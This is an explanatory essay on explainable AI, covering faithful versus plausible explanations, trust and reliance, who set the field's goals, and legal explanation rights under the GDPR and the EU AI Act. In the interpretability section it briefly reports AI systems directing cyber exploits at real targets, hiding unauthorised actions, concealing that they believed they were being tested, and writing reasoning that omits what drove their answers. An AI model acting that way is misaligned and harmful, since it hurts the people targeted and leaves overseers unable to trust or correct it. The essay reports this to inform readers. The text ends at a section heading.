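# Who sets the goals of explainable AI, and how explanations affect public trust

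## What counts as explaining an AI system, and as trusting it?

Explainable AI (XAI) covers the methods and research meant to make the outputs or workings of AI systems understandable. The need for it comes from machine learning. When programmers write a system's rules by hand, anyone who can read the program can find the rule behind a given output. In machine learning, nobody writes down the rules. A training procedure instead adjusts numbers inside the model until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Lenders, employers, hospitals and courts use such models to help decide about people. Researchers and legislators have asked for explanations partly so that a doctor or loan officer can catch the model's mistakes, and partly so that the people affected, and citizens generally, will trust the technology. Explanations may achieve one of these aims without the other. The result depends largely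 on who decides what a system must explain and on what people do with the explanation. Both "explanation" and "trust" also have several meanings, and much of the confusion in the field comes from switching between them.

### Why nobody can read the reasons off the parameters

With some models, it is easy to see the reasons for a decision. A credit scorecard adds points for a high income, subtracts points for a missed payment, and approves the loan if the total clears a cutoff. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, works similarly, giving each input one weight and adding up the weighted inputs. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) gives the usual reason for calling such methods "inherently interpretable": they are simple enough for an expert in the subject to see how changing an input would change the output.

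A deep learning model also uses weighted sums, but arranges them in layers. The first layer computes many weighted sums of the inputs and passes each through a simple non-linear function, for instance one that turns every negative number into zero. The next layer computes weighted sums of those results, and so on. An engineer can inspect all the weights, which are the model's parameters, and can even copy out every multiplication that led to one refused loan, but won't find a parameter that means "income too low". Income feeds into many sums, and whether a given sum has any effect depends on whether the other inputs push it above zero, so an extra £1,000 of income might help one applicant and make no difference to another.

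The problem is worse for larger models. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) considered it extremely hard to convey millions of interconnected variables to a layperson in a form they could reason with. The largest models now have trillions of parameters.

Researchers have tried to understand the intermediate units of a network, called neurons, one at a time. A famous neuron in an image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Examples like this persuaded much of the field that networks represent unrelated concepts with the same neurons when they have too few neurons to separate them, a hypothesis called "superposition". Cammarata now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread this evidence and that people can understand most neurons after all. Even if this is right, knowing what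 a neuron responds to is not enough to explain why the bank turned down an applicant. Two leading laboratories have also moved away from trying to give a complete account of a network's mechanisms. Anthropic's team now concentrates on nearer-term safety work, as Lindsey (2026) describes in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Google DeepMind's team had reported a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

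### One refused loan

So explanations of deep models mostly come from somewhere other than the parameters. Most are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them for a model that already exists. Suppose a bank's neural network recommends refusing a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the bank refuses it. This example is common in the literature but slightly artificial, because, as *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling* (2021) points out, consumer lenders in practice use interpretable scorecards approved by their regulators. It is still the easiest case for seeing how the kinds of explanation differ.

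The bank could give the applicant a *feature attribution*, which scores how much each input contributed to the output: income minus 30, existing debts minus 12, ten years with the same employer plus 8. For a text or an image, the scores usually appear as a heat map. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) stress in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that such scores are claims about the model. One can test them, since removing the inputs with the highest scores should change the decision and removing those with the lowest should not. The applicant does not learn from "income minus 30" how much more income would have been enough.

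A *counterfactual explanation* states what would have had to differ for the output to change. In the standard example, from Wachter and colleagues, an applicant who earned £30,000 was refused a loan and would have got it with an income of £45,000. The explanation assumes that everything else about the applicant stays the same, and a computer finds it by searching for small changes that flip the decision. It describes how the decision depends on outside facts without describing the network's internal logic. Wachter and colleagues consider this an advantage because they want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time.

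But there is usually more than one counterfactual. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) imagines an applicant refused by a bank who could have qualified either by cutting debt by $5,000 and saving more, or by finding a job that paid $500 more a week. Which option is easier depends on the applicant's circumstances, and the bank knows little about those. The advice also assumes that the bank will still use the same model when the applicant reapplies.

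The bank might instead show *similar examples*, such as four earlier borrowers with comparable incomes and debts, three of whom fell behind on repayments. This is easy to grasp, but the applicant has to guess which similarity mattered. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies of people making decisions with AI advice, reports that examples and feature attributions are the two kinds of explanation experimenters use most.

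An *overview of the whole model* interests an auditor more than it does the applicant. One common form is a short decision tree or list of rules that imitates the network, such as "refuse if income is below £35,000 and debts are above £8,000". Researchers measure its fidelity, which is how often it reaches the same decision as the network. A tree that agrees with the network in 95 cases out of 100 may be a very useful summary, but the applicant's case may be one of the five where the two disagree.

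Finally, the bank could give the file to a large language model and ask for *written reasons*. The model might write that income is low relative to the repayments. Many current models generate such text before their answer, as a step-by-step "chain of thought". This is the most readable kind of explanation, and it needs no separate method. But the reasons are also generated text, and nothing in how the model produces them guarantees that the answer was based on them.

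### Clear and false

That last worry applies to every kind of explanation. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation, and complain that researchers often conflate the two.

In the loan example, suppose the network relied mostly on the applicant's postcode, while the explanation cites income. The applicant's income really is low, a human underwriter might well have refused the loan for that reason, and the applicant finds the explanation reasonable. But it is a false account of this refusal. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) makes the general point that an explanation can be plausible and objectively correct but still unfaithful, if the model reached the same conclusion in another way. This can do serious damage if, for example, the postcode was standing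 in for ethnicity, because the explanation then hides the one fact the applicant would have wanted to contest. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's real reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in that case.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot tell by inspecting an explanation whether it is faithful to the model, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. If people make better decisions with the explanation than without it, that does not prove it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose heat-maps highlight random meaningful words whenever the output is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would find the punctuation unconvincing,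 reject those outputs and do better at the task, even though every heat-map was unfaithful.

A test that the explanation could fail does help. One such test replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers, which erases anything it had learned about lending. If the explanation method still returns the same chart, the chart cannot have been describing what the model had learned. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes this point from earlier work on image models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that feature attribution and several other techniques can all produce plausible-looking explanations of randomly initialised networks. Its title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which standard statistical methods produced signs of social emotion in a dead fish.

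To test whether a model's written reasons are faithful, researchers plant a cue in a question and check whether the reasons mention it. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) added cues to multiple-choice exam questions and looked at the cases where a cue influenced the answer. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, described the cue's influence in 59% of these cases, compared with 7% for an ordinary model from the same company. Its written reasons still left out something that had affected the answer in about four cases out of ten. Chua and Evans tested only this one aspect of faithfulness, and the studies surveyed in *Lie to Me* (2026) suggest that the result varies with the model and the task.

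There is also little reason to expect the reasons models write out to become steadily better explanations. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent Anthropic model, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out the reasoning. If models leave more of their reasoning unwritten, the reasons they do write can be accurate and still leave out most of what matters.

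No explanation method is likely to be perfectly faithful to the model. An explanation short enough to read approximates the model, so it loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg call the strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and suggest asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular use. They would ask the same question about models that are supposed to be interpretable by design.

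### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude. Most researchers start by defining it as, roughly, the belief that a system will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) takes this definition from 2004 work on automation. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire.

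Reliance means following a system's output. It often goes with trust, but Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, note that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for it, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. For example, a loan officer who is short of time may accept the outputs of a system she doesn't trust, while a colleague who trusts the system may still overrule it on the kinds of business he knows well.

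Neither of these shows whether the system is trustworthy, meaning that it deserves trust. Trustworthiness is a property of the system or of the institution behind it. A system's trustworthiness depends largely on what it can do, while a bank's also depends on, for instance, whether anybody corrects the errors. People who trust a system too much rely on it beyond its abilities, and people who trust it too little leave a good tool unused.

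A refused loan applicant never uses the system and has no output to accept or reject. Wachter and colleagues had people in this position in mind when they wrote that trust between those who control data and those whom the data describe is essential if society is to accept automated decisions. Public trust is broader still, covering citizens' trust in AI systems and in the institutions that use them, whether or not those citizens operate the systems themselves. We may learn a lot about reliance from an experiment on loan officers, but almost nothing about public trust.

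For people who operate a system, the usual aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Overreliance is the share of wrong outputs that the user accepts, and underreliance is the share of right outputs that the user rejects. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) uses this definition of overreliance.

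Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis review count reliance differently. Participants first answer alone, then see the AI's advice and may revise their answer. This separates people who changed their answer after seeing the advice from people who already agreed with it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that one cannot infer reliance when the person's first answer matched the AI's. The formulas that Raees and Papangelis collect therefore divide by the number of cases in which the person and the AI first disagreed, so an "overreliance rate" from one study may not be comparable with a rate from another. Schoeffer and colleagues prefer to study people who see the recommendation straight away, because many real decisions have no separate first answer and because people may cling to an answer once they have given it.

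### A hundred decisions

A hypothetical example shows how reliance on an AI affects the number of correct decisions. The AI is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a user decides all 100 with its help, first without explanations and then with them. With only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong output always gives the right decision. The number of correct decisions is the number of right outputs accepted plus the number of wrong outputs rejected.

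| | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 76 | 78 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | 16 | 18 |
| Agreement with the AI | 92 | 96 |
| Right outputs rejected | 4 | 2 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 4 | 2 |
| Correct decisions | 76 + 4 = 80 | 78 + 2 = 80 |
| Underreliance | 4/80 = 5% | 2/80 = 2.5% |
| Overreliance | 16/20 = 80% | 18/20 = 90% |

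With explanations, the user follows the AI more often but decides no better, because the two extra right outputs accepted are offset by two extra wrong ones. The user could have scored 80 by accepting every output unread. With an AI of this accuracy, a score of 80 is compatible with any level of agreement from 60 to 100, so neither the score nor the level of agreement can be used to measure the other.

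The score also hides a change in how well the user judges the AI's outputs. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate the expected score of someone who cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones and rejects some at random. At 92% agreement, such a person would get 0.92 × 80 + 0.08 × 20 = 75.2 decisions right on average, and at 96% agreement, 77.6. Our user beat chance by 4.8 decisions without explanations and by only 2.4 with them. So with explanations the user followed the AI more often but was, by this measure, half as discerning, and the two effects happened to offset each other. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the same two quantities, how often people follow the AI and how well they distinguish one case from another.

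Whether the exchange was even neutral depends on how much harm the errors do. If the AI's mistakes are mostly refusing people who would have repaid, accepting two more of those mistakes means unfairly turning away more people, which the total of 80 does not reflect.

Increasing trust and improving decisions are different goals, and an explanation can achieve the first without the second. A bank could call the rise from 92 to 96 a success if it had introduced explanations to make its staff more willing to follow the system, but not if it had wanted fewer bad loans and fewer unfair refusals.

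## Who has set the goals of explainable AI so far?

The people who fund, build and deploy AI systems have mostly decided what explanations are for. They usually say explanations should help "the user", but this user has often been a colleague of the system's builders, and seldom someone like a loan applicant the bank turned down.

### A programme for analysts and operators

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, made an early and influential push for explainable AI. It called for proposals in August 2016, and its teams worked from May 2017 until 2021. The agency's page on the programme, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, lists two aims, which were to make models more explainable while keeping them accurate and to enable people to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Appropriate trust is a more demanding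 goal than getting operators to follow machines more often.

Gunning was the first manager of DARPA's explainable AI programme. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), he and Aha define the target as an end user who depends on a system's recommendations or actions and therefore needs to understand the system's reasons. Their examples are an intelligence analyst who has to decide which of an algorithm's alerts to pursue, and an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle along a route.

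DARPA chose two test problems, each combining a major type of machine learning with something the Department of Defense wanted. One was to classify events in large collections of video and other media, for intelligence analysis. The other was to control an autonomous system on simulated missions, using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. These were sensible choices for a defence agency, but they determined early who counted as a user. Users included the analyst who looks through the footage but not the people in it, although a false alarm could harm them far more than it harms the analyst.

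DARPA also started by assuming a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Gunning and Aha saw an apparently inherent tension between the two, and illustrated it with a graph on which deep learning was the most accurate and least explainable method and decision trees were the reverse. The graph, which they called "notional", showed the supposed pattern and plotted no measurements. By the end, the programme had produced some evidence against a fixed trade-off. Matt Turek, who took over from Gunning, gives one example in his slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. A team at Berkeley used algorithms designed to explain an image classifier to check whether it was looking at the right parts of the picture. This raised the classifier's accuracy on a set of bird photographs from 82.3% to 85.0%, with smaller gains for dogs and aircraft.

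DARPA asked for more evidence than most of the field did. Gunning and Aha wrote that an explanation has to be judged by how it helps people, which requires psychological experiments, although measuring explainability automatically would be convenient. They planned for each team to have people do a task with explanations, without them, with partial explanations, and with an ordinary system that could not give any. The teams would measure whether users were satisfied, whether they could predict what the system would do, how well they did the task, and whether they trusted the system at the right times. About 12,700 people took part in the programme's studies, most of them online and unsupervised.

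Turek lists mixed results. Users preferred systems that gave explanations, but explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the mental effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong. Turek gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to know how much weight to give these findings. The preference for explanations is the result least relevant to DARPA's goal, because people can like an explanation that doesn't help them judge when to trust the system.

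One of the studies shows that whether a system succeeds depends on the goal chosen for it. Rutgers University and GE Healthcare built a system that read medical images for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which Turek describes as a common battlefield trauma. The system explained its readings by showing radiologists similar examples. With the examples, the radiologists could predict the algorithm's reading better than they could predict whether the patient had the condition. For DARPA this was a success, because a user who can anticipate a system can better manage it, though a patient would presumably care more about the diagnosis.

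The programme's managers had planned to test all the teams on common problems, but decided that they would learn more from a variety of problems. They had also asked a team of psychologists to turn theories of explanation into a computational model. This proved too ambitious, but the team did produce descriptive models that helped in designing the experiments. The managers also concluded that no single kind of explanation works for everyone. In Turek's slides, developers want fine detail so that they can improve a system, end users want help with a decision, and regulators want to know that the decisions are defensible. This audience is broader than the analyst and the operator, but it still doesn't include a separate group for the people a system makes decisions about.

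### Researchers as their own audience

In 2017, the year DARPA's teams started work, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg argued in *Explainable AI* that most AI researchers were building explanations for themselves. They took the idea from Alan Cooper's book *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum*, which blames bad software on programmers making the design decisions and ending up designing for people like themselves. Miller and colleagues thought the same would happen if the experts who understand a model best decided what counts as a good explanation of it. They wanted researchers to start from what psychologists and philosophers know about explanation, for instance that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of a particular alternative. They also wanted researchers to test their explanations on people.

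To see whether researchers were doing either, Miller and colleagues looked at a reading list for a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. This was a reasonable choice because others in the field had suggested the papers. They set aside one of the 23 papers, a survey of cognitive science, and judged 17 of the other 22 to be about explainable AI. Eleven of these 17 cited no research on how people explain things, and only one built its method on such research. Four evaluated their explanations with data on human behaviour, ten did not, and the other three were reviews or position papers with nothing to evaluate.

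This is a tiny sample, and Miller and colleagues present it as an illustration. They also don't ask every paper to include an experiment on people, since simpler tests can be enough early on. Their reading of the psychology complicates the case for designing around users, because people tend to prefer a simple explanation even when a more complicated one is more likely to be true. A researcher who optimised for what users like could therefore end up with explanations that are plausible but don't accurately describe how the system works.

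A much larger count suggests that little has changed. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. They then narrowed the search to papers on human testing, checked the results, and confirmed it in only 128 papers, or 0.7% of the total.

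The 0.7% figure is almost certainly too low, although the arithmetic is right. Suh and colleagues read only the 253 papers whose title or abstract matched the narrower search, and counted the other 18,001 as having no human test. An abstract matched only if it had a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "evaluation", "test", "feedback" or "interview". "Study" was not among the second words, so the search would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study", a very common name for this kind of experiment. It would also have missed one that said only that the researchers had recruited forty doctors.

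Suh and colleagues respond that even if they were off by a factor of ten, the share would be only 7%. But they could be off by more than that. They themselves cite a review of 300 papers from leading conferences in which about one in five evaluated explanations with users, and another of 25 papers on reinforcement learning in which eight did. Those reviews covered different kinds of paper, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but something like a fifth seems a better guess than 0.7% for papers that propose a new method. (Suh and colleagues also write that none of the papers in the 2017 check included empirical testing, whereas the table in that paper shows that four of the 17 on topic did.)

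Suh and colleagues removed 16 off-topic papers from those they read, which left 237. All 237 had abstracts that mentioned human evaluation, feedback or something similar, but in 109 of them (46%), nobody had tested the explanations on people. Some authors argued that their method was explainable by design and so needed no test. Others had only used data from humans to train the system.

Many of the tests that did take place were weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part. Some tests used students in place of pilots or doctors, and some relied on two or three experts. In many tests, participants only had to say whether they thought the output was explainable, or compare it with an obviously worse alternative. A participant could think the output was explainable without understanding the model or knowing when to overrule it.

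### Explanations that stay inside the company

Companies could in principle have corrected for this, since they have real users and a reason to keep them happy. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about fifty people at roughly thirty organisations to find out whether companies had done so. About twenty were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation methods. The other thirty or so came from organisations that mostly belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit of companies, academics and civil society groups.

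The most common audience for explanations was the engineers who had built the model, followed by domain experts. The engineers used explanations to check the model before release, for instance by asking whether the most important inputs made sense. Bhatt and colleagues describe eight deployed uses in a table. Explanations went to engineers in five of them, and to loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators in the other three. In one of the eight, a healthcare organisation used counterfactual explanations for a model concerned with access to Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. Wachter and colleagues had proposed counterfactuals for the people affected by a decision, but here they went to the engineers.

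The data scientists who had no explanation tools yet mostly wanted them for similar reasons. They wanted to find out why a model did badly on some inputs, which inputs they could drop, and whether its behaviour was drifting after release. Some also mentioned people outside the company. One firm needed to give customers reasons for its underwriting decisions, and another needed to answer complaints.

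Few explanations reached people outside the organisations, partly for technical reasons. Computing which training examples most influenced an output can take too long, and many methods for finding counterfactuals return changes that nobody could make in real life. Detailed explanations can also leak private information about the training data. Organisations also worried about the content of the explanations. They generally treated their domain experts' judgement as the truth, and explanations often conflicted with that judgement, in part because the models had picked up spurious correlations. Engineers can use such conflicts to find bugs, but a company may not want its customers to see them.

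Bhatt and colleagues also found that organisations had no clear way of deciding why they wanted an explanation. One research scientist said that explainability was "strongly advised and marketed by higher-ups", and in some places it had become a formality.

The interviews took place before the spread of chatbots that write out reasons for anyone who asks, so outsiders probably see a much larger share of explanations today. The interviewees were mainly executives, engineers, researchers and professors, so we learn from the study what organisations did with explanations, but very little about what customers would have wanted from them.

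### What the laboratories look for in the largest models

A few companies set the goals of most explainable AI research on the largest models, because they own the models and employ many of the researchers. They usually call this work "interpretability", meaning the study of what happens inside a model.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the goal of developing the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI. This check-up would show whether a model tended to lie or seek power, or could be tricked into ignoring its safeguards. Anthropic's target was that interpretability would "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Its approach was to break a model down into understandable parts. Researchers had found more than 30 million "features", or combinations of neurons that correspond to a concept, in one mid-sized model, and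 had begun to trace how features trigger one another. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model first activated a feature for Texas and then one for Austin. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, which would mean the researchers had mapped only a small fraction of them.

Twenty months later, the team doing this work had turned mainly to safety research that it expects to be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is that developers may lose the ability to catch problems by reading what models write. OpenAI has reported that this kind of monitoring works less well on GPT-6 Astra than on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have already directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and somebody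 has to work out why.

The purpose has changed less than the method. Both Amodei and Lindsey want to find dangerous faults. Amodei was optimistic that a nearly complete map of the model would arrive in time, though he worried that AI was advancing too fast. Lindsey's team is no longer waiting for the map. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the tools used in the new approach. One copy of a language model writes a description of the numbers inside the model at a given moment, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward faithful or even readable descriptions, so the researchers checked important findings by other methods. Anthropic used the tool when it audited Claude Opus 4.6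 before release, and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested and did not say so.

Google DeepMind's team, which had changed its approach earlier, reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it now chooses problems partly by its comparative advantage. According to a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, an important influence was Anthropic's earlier work on whether a Claude model knew it was being tested. So the laboratories seem to take their goals partly from one another.

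Nearly all of this is meant for developers. Lindsey mentions a need to tell the public clearly why models misbehave, but that means a company explaining its own product after an incident. Amodei's essay refers only indirectly to people who are refused loans. He points out that the law requires mortgage decisions to be explainable, which keeps opaque models out of that market, and says Anthropic will try to gain a commercial advantage in industries that highly value explanations.

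### The case for letting developers choose

There are good reasons to leave these decisions to developers. They know what is feasible, and outsiders can easily ask for something that no method can deliver. Amodei argued against requiring companies to run "AI MRI" tests yet, saying it wasn't clear what a law should tell them to do. Later events support him. If a government had made full decomposition of models a legal goal in early 2025, it would have committed companies to an agenda that two of the leading laboratories have since moved away from.

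Developers also need to find faults, and everybody benefits when they fix one. An explanation can help an applicant contest one refusal, but an engineer who discovers that the model relies on a spurious correlation can correct it for every future applicant, including those who would never have read an explanation. This argument is even stronger for the largest models, because users cannot see when a model has identified its situation as a likely test, while developers might be able to.

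I think the weak point is what counts as a fault.

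## What do laws and standards require AI systems to explain?

If a bank's model relies heavily on postcodes, an applicant refused a loan because of their postcode would probably object, even though the bank's engineers may see no fault in a model that predicts repayments well. Legislators in Europe and the United States have given such applicants a legal claim to an explanation, regardless of what the developers would choose to explain. Standards bodies have also written voluntary goals for explainable AI.

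The table lists the main legal duties. The European Union duties come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and the AI Act, which is taking effect in stages. The American duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it.

| Rule | Who must explain | To whom | What | For what purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
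| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | The organisation that controls the data | People whose data it holds, without their asking | That it makes automated decisions, "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the likely consequences | Fair and transparent use of data |
| GDPR, Article 15 | The same organisation | The same people, when they ask | The same information | Checking that the use of their data is lawful, and contesting decisions |
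| AI Act, Article 13 | The provider of a high-risk system | The organisations that deploy it | How to interpret the outputs, and the system's limits | Appropriate use |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | An affected person who asks | The system's role in the decision, and the decision's main elements | Letting people exercise their rights |
| Regulation B (US) | The lender | An applicant it refuses | The specific principal reasons | Exposing discrimination, and showing applicants what to improve |

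### The dispute over the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated processing, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person get a human at the company to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

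Recital 71 of the GDPR mentions an explanation for automated decisions, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application, but Article 22 does not. Recitals are the introductory paragraphs of an EU law. They help courts interpret the articles but don't create duties by themselves.

In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) argued that the law gives nobody a right to have a particular decision explained. They pointed out that the European Parliament had proposed putting such a right in the binding text, but the final version mentioned it only in the recital. They also read "meaningful information about the logic involved" narrowly. The phrase appears in Articles 13, 14 and 15, and Article 13 requires a company to give the information when it collects the data, before it has made any decision, so they concluded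 that the phrase could only refer to how the system works in general. In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, Selbst and Powles (2017) disagreed, arguing that the information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it and sufficient for them to use their other rights, including the right to contest the decision.

On the narrow reading, a bank could tell the applicant with £30,000 a year that it scores income, debts and employment history. The applicant could have learned that before applying, and it would not help them challenge the result.

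### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of this dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, found that her finances were not good enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency had already told CK what her score was and that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It challenged the order in court, claiming that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. In October 2019 the court ruled that the information she had received was not enough for her to understand how the agency had arrived at the score.

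CK still received no new information. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already done its duty. CK challenged the decision in a Viennese court, which asked an expert what the agency had to tell her. The expert said it owed her the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. So that she could check this information, the expert said the agency should also provide a list of scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

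The Viennese court had also noticed that the information the agency sent CK described her credit standing as very good, whereas the profiling behind the refusal had rated her unable to afford €10 a month. The agency's account of equal weighting apparently did not describe the process that led to the refusal.

The judges in Luxembourg first examined the word "meaningful", whose sense varies between languages. The Dutch version stresses usefulness, the Romanian relevance and the Polish importance, while the English and German words can also suggest that the information is easy to understand. The judges decided that all these meanings count. They then looked at the context, particularly Article 12, which requires companies to communicate in a concise, intelligible and easily accessible form. Finally, they considered the purpose of Article 15. People cannot effectively contest an automated decision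 if they don't understand the reasons for it, so the judges concluded that the article must give them "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result in their case.

The Court of Justice of the European Union requires the explanation to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, and to let the person understand which of their data the system used. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. The company also cannot simply hand over a complex formula or a detailed account of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. Much of what the expert had asked for would therefore not have been an adequate explanation by itself. The judges suggested that the Viennese court might accept telling CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is very close to the counterfactual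 explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed eight years earlier.

The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement, at least on paper. An explanation that cites the applicant's income when the decision was based on their postcode would not meet it, however reasonable it sounded. But explanations must also be concise, which makes faithfulness harder to achieve because a short explanation of a complicated model leaves things out. The judges did not say how much a company may leave out before its explanation is no longer faithful.

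The judges ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. It has to do this case by case, so the judges ruled out an Austrian provision that denied access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a business secret. A trade secret may limit what a person learns, but it shouldn't be a reason to tell them nothing.

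This seems a sensible compromise. A person like CK could not have checked the agency's formula alone, and an authority can examine it without publishing it. But the compromise depends on authorities having the staff and expertise to examine such formulas, and on people being willing to pursue a complaint. The judgment came more than five years after an Austrian court first ruled in CK's favour, in a dispute about €10 a month, and the case then had to return to the court in Vienna.

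The right also covers only decisions that a machine makes alone. The same court narrowed this exclusion in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. But if a loan officer really weighs the model's recommendation against other evidence, the GDPR's right to an explanation probably does not apply.

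### Two articles of the AI Act, with different dates

Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap. It covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, so it can apply when a human makes the final decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article covers the uses of AI listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure. These include hiring, education, access to public benefits and, as the trade association Leaseurope points out, assessing whether people are creditworthy. It does not cover AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, so a patient whose doctor relied on an AI medical device has no right to an explanation under Article 86.

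The explanation it requires is also less detailed than the one in CK's case. The deployer has to describe the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A bank might comply by telling an applicant that an officer made the decision, gave considerable weight to an automated score, and was mainly concerned about income and debts. That wouldn't tell the applicant how the model produced the score.

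Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limits and, where applicable, its technical ability to provide information that helps to explain its output. This information is for the bank, as the deployer, rather than the applicant, much as DARPA's explanations were for the analyst. The two articles can work together, with the provider informing the bank and the bank informing the applicant.

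The duties in that chain now take effect out of order. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. But the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 13 is in Section 2, so it moves to December 2027 for credit scoring. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the Omnibus does not change its date. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, gives the general rule that provisions the Omnibus did not postpone apply from 2 August 2026. On this reading, people have had the right to an explanation since August 2026, although the provider does not yet have to give the bank the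 information it may need to provide one. The bank's duty under the Act to tell people that it uses a high-risk system is in Section 3, so it is also postponed.

The right to an explanation under Article 86 may have little effect before December 2027. The European Union also amended Article 111, which exempts older systems. For high-risk systems already on the market when the Chapter III duties begin, the Act now applies to operators, including deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly on or after that date. For credit scoring the date is 2 December 2027, so every system in use today counts as older. Read literally, Article 111 exempts a bank from Article 86 for as long as it keeps using today's model without significant design changes.

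The literal reading can reasonably be disputed. The Omnibus's recital on the grace period covers placing systems on the market, certifying them, and the provider's duty to comply after a redesign, but it does not mention taking a right away from affected people. A court may have to decide. Either way, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

### Specific reasons for refusing credit

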